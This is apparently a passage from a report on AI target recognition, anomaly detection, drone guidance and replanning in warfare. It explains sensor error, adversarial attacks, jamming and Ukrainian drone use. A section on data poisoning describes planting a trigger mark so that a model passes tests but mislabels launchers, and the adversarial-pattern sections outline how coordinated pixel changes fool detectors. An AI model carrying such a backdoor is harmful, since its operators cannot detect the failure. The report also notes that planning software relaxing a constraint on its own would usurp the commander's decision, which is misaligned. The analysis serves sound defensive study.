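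None of these measures shows whether the scores are well calibrated. If only half of the labels with scores near 0.7 are right, engineers can rescale the scores so that 0.7 becomes 0.5. The correction holds only while the mix of objects is similar to the mix in the test, and the mix in the field can be very different.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through a region and 20 are of the type a force is looking for. A detector finds 95 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It produces 19 true alarms and about 100 false ones (1 percent of 9,980), so only about 16 percent of its alarms are correct.

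In a test set where half of the vehicles were of the wanted type, 99 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. The detector works just as well on the road, but wanted vehicles are much rarer there, so the small share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags outnumbers them.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The detector labels 99 percent of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but software that never flagged anything would score 99.8 percent. Raising recall barely helps. Even if the detector found all 20 vehicles it is meant to find, only 17 percent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent instead would raise that share to about 66 percent.

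A second sensor can do even better if its errors are independent of the first's. The table assumes that both sensors have the same error rates and that the force acts only when both flag a vehicle.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Two fully independent sensors | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 18 | 11 | 62% |
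| Two sensors that make the same mistakes | 19 | 100 | 16% |

The third row is probably closest to practice. A camera and a radar fail for different reasons, but both can mistake a lorry loaded with pipes for a launcher because the two have similar shapes.

### What the MSTAR scores measured

A detector's error rates, which the example treated as fixed, depend in practice on how closely new images resemble the training images. This is especially clear in SAR. A vehicle in a SAR image is mostly a cluster of bright points where metal surfaces reflect the radar signal back, and turning the vehicle slightly can move the brightest points. Tall objects appear to lean towards the radar, and overlapping echoes cover the whole image in a grainy pattern called speckle.

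For about three decades, researchers have measured progress mainly on MSTAR, a set of SAR images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. It shows ten military vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a ZIL-131 lorry. In the standard test, the training images come from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and the test images from one at 15 degrees. Modern models classify about 99 percent of the test images correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, although its vehicles sit in the centre of the picture on grass and most of the public images come from one location.

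Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested what those scores depend on by removing the vehicles. Shaya blacked out a central square 96 pixels wide in each 128-pixel-wide image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A model trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground, so the model can recognise the place where each vehicle stood. Radar researchers have warned of this since 2004.

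In the reverse test, with the surroundings blacked out and only the vehicle visible, the score was 98.5 percent. The vehicles alone therefore contain enough information to tell them apart, but a score of 99 percent on the full images doesn't show how much of that information a model used.

### What happens when the conditions change

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR as a harder test. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four angles and in two radar bands. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so the real number is about 97,000. All the vehicles are civilian, so the results are better evidence of how recognition degrades than of how well it would find a rocket launcher.

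Liu and colleagues then trained ten models and changed one condition at a time. The table shows the best accuracy any model reached in each test. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

| What changed | Training images | Test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% of all images, chosen at random | The other 30% | 96.4% |
| Radar band | X band | Ku band (shorter waves) | 89.2% |
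| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | One combination | The other three | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Azimuth (the side from which the radar sees the vehicle) | 0–60° | 60–360° | 29.0% |

The models performed fairly well under changes to the radar signal but badly under changes of place and viewpoint, which a moving force can't avoid. The matched test was also a poor guide to which model to choose. SARATR-X scored highest on that test, at 96.4 percent, but fell to 19.5 percent in new scenes. HDANet, the best model in new scenes, scored only 16.4 percent when the vehicles faced another way.

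For many military purposes, recognition would work somewhat better than these figures suggest. Telling 40 types apart is hard, and confusing two makes of lorry matters much less than confusing a lorry with a launcher. Accuracy on broader categories would probably be higher.

Shaya repeated the scene test with a standard image model, which scored 96.8 percent on familiar scenes and 22.8 percent on new ones. Blacking out the surroundings raised the score on new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had been misleading the model. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Much of the remaining loss may come from changes in how the vehicles themselves look, since buildings and trees in the new scenes cover parts of them or add reflections.

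Shaya also measured the effect of the depression angle, using the same number of training images in every run. When the closest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, average accuracy was 57 percent. It fell to 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. A force that can collect only a limited number of images should therefore take them near the angle at which it expects to fly.

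Forces rarely have a complete set of images for every vehicle, and an uneven collection causes further errors. In one of Shaya's tests, no vehicle type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, and the model got 22.4 percent right. When most types had training images at the test angle, accuracy on the few without them fell to 9.0 percent, because the model mistook most of these vehicles for types it had seen from that angle. An army is likely to have many images of its own vehicles and few of an enemy's newest ones, so it could have the same problem without noticing.

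Cameras have similar trouble with weather. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on simulated drone pictures of a city. The detector trained on clear weather had an F1 score of 0.68 in clear weather, but between 0.15 and 0.41 on three sets of pictures that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. Detectors trained on a single kind of bad weather did better, scoring around 0.57 on a set where the clear-weather detector scored 0.31. On the hardest set, no detector scored above 0.32.

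Ngu and colleagues also added rules that discard implausible detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps a vehicle. On one set, these rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.35 to 0.62, so an analyst could trust its detections much more. Its recall fell from 0.27 to 0.25, meaning it still missed three-quarters of the objects.

All of these losses came from ordinary differences in terrain, weather and viewpoint, and nobody had tried to deceive the software.

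### Foundation models and simulated images

One response is to train on far more data. A foundation model first learns general features from a large collection of unlabelled images, typically by filling in parts hidden during training. Engineers then adapt it to a specific task with a smaller set of labelled examples. SARATR-X is one such model, trained on about 180,000 SAR images.

When Shaya removed the vehicles from the images, the foundation model SARATR-X scored higher than the standard model, by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR. This is a bad sign because it means SARATR-X had learned more from the background. The two models were about equally accurate on complete images, so the usual benchmark did not reveal the difference. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that learning to fill in hidden patches teaches a model a lot about terrain texture.

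In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) train a newer version of the model to restore contrasts between neighbouring areas instead of exact pixels. They argue that restoring exact pixels makes a model learn to reproduce speckle, which differs every time a radar images the same scene. The contrast is a ratio: if one area has a brightness of 20 and the next has 10, the ratio is 2, and it stays at 2 if both brightnesses double. In a test on MSTAR with one labelled image per vehicle type, the change raised accuracy from 71.7 to 93.4 percent.

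The finished model, which learned from about 320,000 images, scored 98.7 percent on MSTAR and 98.4 percent on ATRNet-STAR. For these tests, Li and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, with few labelled images. In this setup, it beat the strongest earlier models they compared it with by 2.8 points on MSTAR and 3.5 on ATRNet-STAR. Needing fewer labels is an advantage when images of a vehicle are scarce. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the model is robust to a change of sensor or resolution, and that they addressed calibration only indirectly. A high MSTAR score also does not rule out the background shortcut, though Shaya's test of removing the vehicle would be an easy way to check for it.

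Simulation is another way to get images of vehicles that a force can't photograph. For *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained models on simulated images of the MSTAR vehicles. At first the models identified only 11 to 26 percent of real images correctly. Adding heavy random noise to the simulated images raised the range to 73 to 92 percent, presumably because the noise stopped the models from relying on fine details that real images lack.

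They trained 50 models in this way, identical except for the random numbers used at the start. On real images from a steeper angle, the worst model scored about 11 percent and the best 96 percent. The test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so these figures are imprecise. Even so, a buyer who tested one model at the usual angle would have had little idea how it would perform at the steeper one.

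Rainey and colleagues tested a way for software to warn that an image is unfamiliar. The method compares the model's internal description of a new image with those of the training images, and flags the new image if it is further from its nearest neighbour than 99 percent of the training images are from theirs. One model flagged 88 percent of the steep-angle images and classified 26 percent of them correctly. Another flagged 96 percent and classified 81 percent correctly. The warnings were more useful on real images from the usual angle, where accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower on flagged images than on the others. A warning is therefore a reason to look at an image again, but a label isn't reliable just because there was no warning.

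### Patterns of life

Pattern-of-life analysis records where a person or vehicle usually goes, and when. Anomaly detection then looks for deviations from that routine. If a lorry has left a farm between 5:30 and 6:30 on 98 of the last 100 mornings, a departure at 2:00 a.m. is unusual, but the records contain nothing about the reason for it.

Intelligence agencies are interested in doing this at scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, supported *BeSTAD* (2025), which detects anomalies in records of human movement. *TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recent general-purpose system learns. The system represents each person's history as a series of visits, each with a place, time, duration and activity. The training software moves some visits to a different place or time, and the model learns to spot the altered ones. It also learns to match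 visits to the person who made them, which gives each person a kind of signature. The model also considers who else was at the same place at about the same time. This could reveal a meeting, but it could also cast suspicion on someone who only shares a bus stop with a suspect.

Researchers measure how well a method finds single abnormal visits by its average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. Hsu and colleagues' method scored 12 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method.

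Researchers mostly test anomaly-detection systems on artificial anomalies, because hardly anyone has verified examples of real ones. *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that collecting real examples would require access to sensitive movement records and proof of what happened in each incident. In the paper's tests, a separate team inserted anomalies into the data using rules it did not share with the model's developers. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it tests only the kinds of anomalies the team thought of.

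*IBAD* (2026) created anomalies by replacing one day in a person's record with another day from the same person or someone else. A model can do well on this test by detecting that a day doesn't fit the person's usual pattern, which has no connection with danger. Some of the normal data was also uncertain, because the GPS records of 70 people did not include what they were doing. The researchers used maps and an LLM to infer the activity at each stop.

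Concluding that unusual behaviour is hostile takes a much larger inference than identifying a vehicle as a lorry. War disrupts everyone's routine, as people flee, drive at night to avoid shelling, and queue for fuel in places they had never visited before. A model trained on peacetime movements would flag much of the population as unusual, but a fighter who keeps his day job and takes the same road every morning may never be flagged.

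### A vehicle leaving a raid

Suppose a drone is watching as soldiers raid a compound at two in the morning. Ninety seconds later, a pickup speeds out of the back gate with its lights off.

Detection is easy with an infrared camera. Classification is fairly easy too, and the software gives "pickup" a score of 0.95. Identification is already doubtful, because a shed hid the pickup for several hours after the drone recorded one in the yard that afternoon, and no camera has shown the driver's face. An intercepted phone signal from the vehicle would identify a handset, which someone else may be carrying.

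The anomaly detector gives the departure its highest score because no vehicle has left the compound at that hour in 60 nights of records. The score is correct, but it is almost useless for telling whether a fighter or a family is leaving, because the raid that made this night different would frighten either.

How strongly driving off during a raid suggests that a driver is a fighter depends on how much more likely fighters are to do it than civilians. Suppose one in four drivers at the compound is a fighter, so the starting odds are 1 to 3. If 90 percent of fighters and 60 percent of civilians would drive off, a fighter is only 1.5 times as likely to do so. The odds rise to 1.5 to 3, and the probability that the driver is a fighter rises from 25 to 33 percent. These numbers are guesses, but an anomaly score can't replace them, because it measures how rare the behaviour is, and rarity alone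 doesn't favour either explanation.

Legal status is even harder to determine, because someone has to apply the law to facts that lie mostly outside the image. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. It also protects fighters who are too badly wounded to fight, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. The pickup could contain an armed man, a wounded one, his children or a neighbour he forced to drive. A clear picture of a rifle would be relevant evidence, but civilians in many places keep rifles too.

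Watching the pickup for longer could help. If it stops to collect armed men, the odds change a great deal. If it stops at a clinic, the odds may hardly change, because fighters and children both need doctors, but the case for holding fire becomes much stronger.

The software could accurately report that a pickup left the compound at 02:01, at 70 km/h and without lights, and that the drone's footage does not show who is inside. A label such as "fleeing fighter" would mix that observation with a guess, and an officer further up the chain of command couldn't separate them. If an analyst later marks the pickup as hostile because it fled, and nobody finds out who was in it, the label may also end up in the next training set. The next model would then learn to classify fleeing vehicles as hostile, and testers who used the same labels would score it as correct.

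## How jamming, deception and lost links change the results

Bad weather and unfamiliar terrain already make recognition software much less accurate. An opponent adds errors designed to mislead, which behave differently from ordinary noise.

Random errors tend to cancel out. If four independent sensors each locate a lorry with a standard deviation of 0.2 km, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1 km. If an opponent shifts all four reports 0.5 km to the east, the average is 0.5 km too far east, but the software still calculates a standard deviation of 0.1 km. Adding more reports with the same shift reduces the calculated standard deviation further but leaves the average 0.5 km too far east.

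Test scores also become less informative. A detector might find 95 percent of the rocket launchers in a test. If an opponent learns that the other 5 percent were all under a certain kind of netting, it can cover every launcher with that netting the next day.

### Denial

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that a radar or radio uses. A radar's signal has to travel to the object and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. The jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. If an aircraft carrying a jammer doubles its distance from the radar, the echo becomes 16 times weaker but the jamming only 4 times weaker, so the radar fails first at long range. The operator typically sees tracks that fade out, or a bright streak that shows the jammer's direction but not its distance.

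Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the signals come from about 20,000 km away and are very faint on arrival. A drone that loses them can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration puts the position off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute, and by 1,800 metres after ten. Every object the drone reports then appears on the operator's map shifted by the same amount, even if the video is clear.

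A cut link stops reports from reaching headquarters and orders from reaching the drone, and the pilot's video freezes. The map at headquarters can look normal for some time because its symbols keep moving without new reports.

### Deception

Denial usually leaves a gap that people notice. Deception gives them a plausible picture, so they have less reason to look again.

Spoofing means transmitting false navigation signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. The operator sees a position that looks normal and gets no warning. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Russia's improved satellite navigation hardware pushed electronic warfare towards spoofing and overloading receivers with corrupted data. Neither side keeps an advantage for long. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More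 Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports a marked improvement in the bombs' accuracy that year, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite equipment.

Decoys can make most of a detector's alarms false. In the earlier example, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent scans 10,000 vehicles, 20 of them of the wanted type, and produces 19 true alarms and 10 false ones. If the opponent adds 40 dummy vehicles and the detector flags 90 percent of them, it produces 36 more false alarms. The operator then sees 65 flagged vehicles, and the share of correct alarms falls from 66 to 29 percent, although the detector is the same as before.

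When camouflage causes detection to fail, the operator sees an empty field. The error is hard to correct because people usually review only the alarms.

An adversary can defeat pattern-of-life analysis by changing its usual behaviour. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before its surprise attack in October 1973, and Israeli analysts mistook the real build-up for another exercise. An anomaly detector using the same records would probably have made the same mistake, because build-ups had become normal by then.

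### Attacks on data and models

Poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from. An opponent might add pictures in which every launcher with a certain mark is labelled "lorry", so that the model learns to associate the mark with lorries. The model still performs normally in tests that don't include the mark, so operators see nothing wrong until an enemy uses it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies train some of their models on open-source data, including social media. An opponent could post poisoned images there.

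An adversarial pattern can mislead a model even if its training data were sound. A very simple model might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel's brightness by one unit typically shifts the total by only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, because most of the changes cancel out. Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way, which shifts it by 100. Real models are more complicated, but small, coordinated changes can mislead them in a similar way. For example, software might fail to detect an oddly painted car that a person watching the same video would see.

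Such a pattern is harder to use on a real object because light, distance and viewing angle all alter the pixels. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a pattern designed in a driving simulator. The researchers printed it on film, applied it to a 1:18-scale model car, and varied the angle, distance and surroundings. The attack succeeded in 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the group of detectors. It had worked better in the simulator, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes.

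*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test with 18 cm 3D-printed vehicles and projected scenery. On one set of images, the detector's scores stayed below 0.55 for one type of camouflage and below 0.22 for another. The researchers had too few pictures to calculate a reliable average precision. The result also depends on the threshold, since a force that flags everything above 0.2 might still find some of these vehicles.

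Both studies show that a printed pattern can still work when photographed with a real camera. They are weak evidence that such a pattern would work on a full-sized lorry covered in mud and half-hidden by trees. A colour pattern also does not change the shape of the lorry's radar echo.

### Why more sensors don't always help

Combining a camera with a radar should make paint less of a problem. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, using five models that combine the two sensors and a public dataset of driving scenes. They altered the data from one sensor at a time. The table shows how much average precision fell for CRN, one of the two models that detect objects, under some of the strongest attacks.

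| Sensor | What the researchers changed | Fall in average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Vertical motion blur | 25% |
| Camera | Distortion from an extra lens | 23% |
| Radar | Distances wrong by 200% | 8% |
| Radar | False points added, equal to half the real ones | 7% |
| Radar | 70% of points removed | 3% |

Three other models estimate distances, and camera attacks hurt them more. In the worst-affected model, even the weakest vertical blur multiplied the average error by 3.5, and the strongest multiplied it by five.

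The object detectors performed well despite false radar data largely because they made little use of radar. They typically find candidate objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match. This removes many false points, but it also means that radar helps little when the camera fails. The system is therefore less protected than a buyer would expect from the number of sensors.

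These attacks were simulated on civilian driving data, and most were forms of blur. An opponent who designed a pattern to fool a particular model might do more damage, though getting it in front of the sensor would be harder than editing a file.

An opponent can also attack several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that fooled both a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The objects evaded every fusion-based detector in the test. A later study used a single object against camera, lidar and radar together.

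Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake a lorry for a launcher one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. Both will make the mistake together one time in 100. A decoy with a launcher's shape and metal surfaces might fool each sensor nine times in ten, so both would be wrong about 81 times in 100. The fusion software would treat their agreement as confirmation that the decoy was a launcher.

Combining different kinds of sensors makes deception harder. A plywood launcher may fool a daylight camera, but it has no warm engine for an infrared camera to detect and sends no radio messages. The benefit depends on how hard it is to fool all the sensors with the same decoy.

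### Defences and their limits

Consistency checks compare sources that should agree. If a drone's satellite receiver shows it moving 500 metres in one second but its motion sensors show 20 metres, the software should treat the receiver as unreliable. A false position that drifts slowly from the true one is harder to detect because motion sensors drift too. A conflict alone also doesn't show which source is wrong. In the driving study, Zhou and colleagues recommend that future systems continuously estimate each sensor's reliability and rely less on one that is failing.

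Software that flags unfamiliar images, as in the Navy and Air Force tests described earlier, may catch a strange paint pattern. It is much less useful against a good decoy, because the decoy resembles the real launchers in the training images.

Engineers can also let the software abstain on doubtful images and refer them to an analyst. Suppose it normally refers 10 images an hour and the analyst can check 20. If an opponent's smoke and netting raise the number to 60, the backlog grows by 40 images every hour. Correct labels then arrive later, even though abstaining has prevented some wrong ones.

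Another defence is to add attacked images to the training data. This takes a lot of computing power, and a new kind of attack can still succeed. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on battlefield data because Russian decoys and camouflage keep changing.

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can compare the ground below with stored images. If its camera finds a river bend and a road junction that also appear on the stored map, the software can calculate the drone's position and correct the error that has built up. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to the government, Ukrainian drones do this. The method struggles over open water, fresh snow or cloud, and a heavily shelled town may no longer match its stored image. The American drone maker Skydio told CSIS that its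 camera-based navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not pick out enough features from higher up. Later improvements raised the limit to 300 metres.

Processing data on the drone reduces the need for a good link. Live video can take millions of bits a second, whereas a message giving an object's type, position and time takes a few hundred bits in total. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukrainian forces accept poor connections as normal and move processing and decisions towards front-line units. But a small, cheap chip can run only a small model.

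### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video through goggles. Most of those in Ukraine are single-use weapons. Jajcay (2025) kept statistics during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team and reported them in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's flights. Another 3 percent failed because Ukrainian forces switched on their own jammers without warning the team.

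One solution to jamming was the fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin glass fibre that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these made up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The fibre can snag on obstacles and makes it hard for the drone to circle or turn back. Jajcay (2025) wrote that 10 km of fibre roughly doubled the cost of a drone.

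The other solution, called terminal guidance, was to let software finish the flight. The pilot marks an object in the video, and the drone's computer follows it from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the drone loses the radio signal. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third drone, a Bumblebee made by a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, lost contact during its descent but still hit the building. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any soldiers.

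Jajcay's experience is already dated in one respect. Axe writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that AI terminal guidance spread widely among small drones in 2025 and among medium-range ones in 2026. One Ukrainian company had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia is pursuing the same technology and that its developers announced serial production of one such drone in May 2025.

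### What the success rates leave out

CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which are not a published count of flights. A strike counts as successful if the drone reaches a "reasonable radius" around the target, even if it does not hit a vulnerable point on it.

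Jajcay's statistics allow a rough check. His team hit the intended target on 43 percent of its flights, and enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. Without jamming, if those lost flights had succeeded as often as the others, the rate would have been 43 / (100 − 31), or about 62 percent. Reaching 70 to 80 percent would take other improvements too. Fewer piloting errors could account for some of the difference, since terminal guidance also takes over the hardest part of the flying.

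The team's success rate depends just as much on which missions Jajcay counts. If he includes those his team declined because of weather, faults or interference, the rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team declined roughly 30 to 53 percent of requests. In most of the team's missions, another weapon had already struck the target.

A hit doesn't always disable a vehicle. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) estimates that 72 percent of FPV drones would hit an armoured vehicle without anti-drone defences, but only 50 percent would disable it. With jamming, interception and extra armour, the estimated share that would disable the vehicle falls to 19 percent. The model's inputs are estimates from interviews, public information and combat footage.

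Manufacturers' claims are weaker evidence. The Bumblebee's direct-hit rate of over 70 percent comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026). The New York Times watched another company's guidance system successfully chase a car for half an hour, but the car was alone and moving slowly, in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way. Technicians in Ukraine told the newspaper that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

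Some figures include only successes. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites analysts' assessment that medium-range drones made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. That is evidence of heavy use, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of drones launched.

Hit rates can also go out of date quickly. The hit rate for GMLRS, a Western guided rocket, fell from 70 percent in 2022 to 30 percent in 2023–2024 and about 8 percent in 2025 as Russian forces adapted. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) takes these figures from RUSI, a British think tank. Hit rates alone can't show how much of the decline came from jamming and how much from other countermeasures.

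### The lost-link dilemma

Terminal guidance is most valuable when the link fails, which is also when a remote reviewer can no longer stop the drone. Ukraine maintains that a human must make every decision to strike (Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes how one guidance module fits this rule. A person chooses the target, and the module continues on its own if the link breaks. The human approval is therefore based on what the pilot saw before losing contact.

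As the technology improves, drones can fly for longer without human review. The guidance system in the car test could at first take control 400 metres from its target, and by summer 2025 it could do so from 2,000 metres. At an assumed 20 metres a second, this lengthened the drone's final approach from 20 seconds to 100. In 100 seconds, a targeted lorry could pull up outside a clinic, or its driver could get out and surrender. During the test, the pilot took back control just before each impact, which he could not have done without a link.

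The software can't be relied on to detect such changes, because it can follow an object without determining whether that object is a lawful target. When the test pilot turned the camera towards his own van, the system gave him the option to lock on to that too. Software can also influence the pilot's selection. A Ukrainian pilot told Hunder that his system has learned to recognise vehicles such as cars and motorcycles and adjusts the point he marks to fit them. If two vehicles are close together, it may be unclear afterwards whether the pilot or the software selected the target.

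A force has to decide in advance what a drone should do when it loses contact:

- It can break off. This keeps a person in control, but the opponent can then stop an attack simply by jamming the link.
- It can wait for the link to return. This uses up the battery, and the target may leave.
- It can continue. This defeats the jammer, but nobody can act on new evidence.

The choice is much easier for a surveillance drone because its mistakes, unlike a strike on the wrong vehicle, can be corrected. If the drone loses contact while watching the convoy's route, it can keep filming and bring the pictures home, and an analyst can fix a wrong label later.

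Fibre-optic drones avoid the dilemma at short range, because the pilot can usually watch and intervene until impact. Their rapid spread in the National Guard is evidence that jamming doesn't always force armies towards autonomy. But the medium-range drones that RSIS describes fly between 30 and 200 km, far beyond the reach of the 10 km cables that Jajcay priced. The rule for what those drones do when they lose their link may determine whether anyone can still call off the attack.

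## How plans are remade while events unfold

When a drone loses its link and turns back or crashes, it leaves a gap in a larger plan that a staff officer or software has to fill. Dynamic replanning means changing a plan already under way because the situation or the available resources have changed. Staffs have long done this with maps and radios. Software can do it in seconds, but only for the parts of the problem that someone has described in numbers or words.

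Repairing a plan changes the part that broke and keeps most of the rest. If a bridge on a convoy's route collapses, a repair sends the lorries over the next bridge and back onto the old road, with the same fuel stop and destination. Planning from scratch works out a new plan from where everyone is now, which might send the convoy through a different valley. In theory, the new plan should be at least as good, since the planner can still choose the repaired plan if it finds nothing better. But planning from scratch takes longer to compute and gives more people new orders, so a staff with only ten minutes will usually repair the old plan.

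### What sets off a new plan

Some triggers for replanning are events, such as a lost drone, a new threat near the route or a change in the commander's orders. Others are thresholds. Suppose a convoy should reach a bridge at 7:00, and engineers will close the bridge at 7:20. If the software replans whenever the convoy is a minute late, it will produce a new route each time a tractor slows the convoy down. If it waits until the predicted arrival passes 7:20, the convoy may already have driven past the turning for an alternative road. A threshold of ten minutes' delay is a reasonable compromise, and developers can test it against records of past journeys. The crudest trigger is a clock that makes the software replan every few minutes, whether or not anything has happened.

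All of these depend on the fused map. A decoy can send the convoy on an unnecessary detour, and a symbol that keeps moving after its reports have stopped does not trigger a new plan.

### Objectives and constraints

A planner needs an objective, which is a number to maximize or minimize, such as a convoy's travel time. It also needs constraints, which are limits that no plan may break, such as fuel, closed airspace and the rules of engagement.

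Whether engineers write a concern into the objective or make it a constraint affects which plans the software can choose. Suppose commanders don't want military lorries driving past a clinic, because the lorries could draw fire. If engineers add a penalty of 20 minutes to the objective, the software will still choose the clinic road whenever it saves more than 20 minutes. A constraint would rule out that road even if every other road were mined.

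Enough constraints can rule out every plan. When that happens, the software should report it and let a person decide which constraint to relax. If the software relaxes one by itself, it makes a decision that belongs to the commander, and the officer who receives the plan may never find out.

### Three drones and three areas

Suppose three surveillance drones have to cover three areas, one each. The table shows how many minutes each drone needs to get there.

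| Drone | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 8 |

A simple planner takes the quickest pairing first. It sends A to area 1 (4 minutes), then C to area 3 (8 minutes), which leaves B with area 2 (12 minutes), for a total of 24 minutes. The best assignment sends B to area 1 (5 minutes), A to area 2 (6 minutes) and C to area 3 (8 minutes), for a total of 19 minutes. This total is lower because A reaches area 1 only one minute sooner than B would, but reaches area 2 six minutes sooner.

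Three drones have only six possible assignments, so the software can check them all, but ten drones have about 3.6 million. Mathematicians worked out in the 1950s how to find the best assignment without checking every one, and a laptop can now do it for hundreds of drones in about a second. The problem is much harder when each drone has to visit several areas in sequence, or when two drones must arrive together. Planners then often settle for a good plan they can find in time.

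Now suppose C's engine fails just before take-off. Each remaining drone can cover one area, so one area will be left uncovered. Minimising total travel time would keep B on area 1 and A on area 2, for a total of 11 minutes, and would drop area 3 just because it is far away.

The commander therefore gives each area a value: 10 for area 1, 6 for area 2 and 10 for area 3. The software subtracts the travel time in minutes and compares the plans:

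- B to area 1 and A to area 3 scores (10 − 5) + (10 − 9) = 6.
- B to area 1 and A to area 2 scores (10 − 5) + (6 − 6) = 5.
- A to area 1 and B to area 3 scores (10 − 4) + (10 − 14) = 2.
- The other three plans score zero or less.

The best plan moves A to area 3. A repair that left both surviving drones with their old orders would score 5. Replanning from scratch scores one point more but changes one order.

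If the commander values area 2 at 8 instead of 6, the score for sending A there rises to 7 and that becomes the best plan, even though the drones, distances and sensor reports haven't changed. The best plan changes when the value of area 2 passes 7. No sensor can measure whether the area is worth 6 or 8, so a person has to judge that, perhaps in a few seconds.

How many points to subtract per minute is also a judgement. If each minute subtracts half a point instead of a whole one, A goes to area 3 by 13 points to 12.5, even with area 2 valued at 8.

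### Planning a short way ahead

Few predictions about a battle are still useful six hours later. In rolling-horizon planning, the software plans a short period ahead, such as an hour, carries out the first ten minutes, and then plans another hour ahead from the new situation. This keeps the calculation small and uses new reports at every step.

The horizon can be too short. Suppose the software looks 20 minutes ahead and replans every ten. The convoy comes to a fork where the north road is faster at first, but the map already shows a destroyed bridge 25 minutes along it. The bridge lies beyond the horizon, so the software chooses the north road. Ten minutes later the bridge is 15 minutes away, and the new plan takes it into account. The convoy has to drive ten minutes back to the fork, losing 20 minutes in total.

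A 30-minute horizon would have prevented this. But longer horizons need more computing, and the later part of the plan depends on guesses about what the enemy will do. Engineers often keep the short horizon and add a rough estimate of the whole remaining journey, which would also have ruled out the north road.

### Agreeing on a plan over poor links

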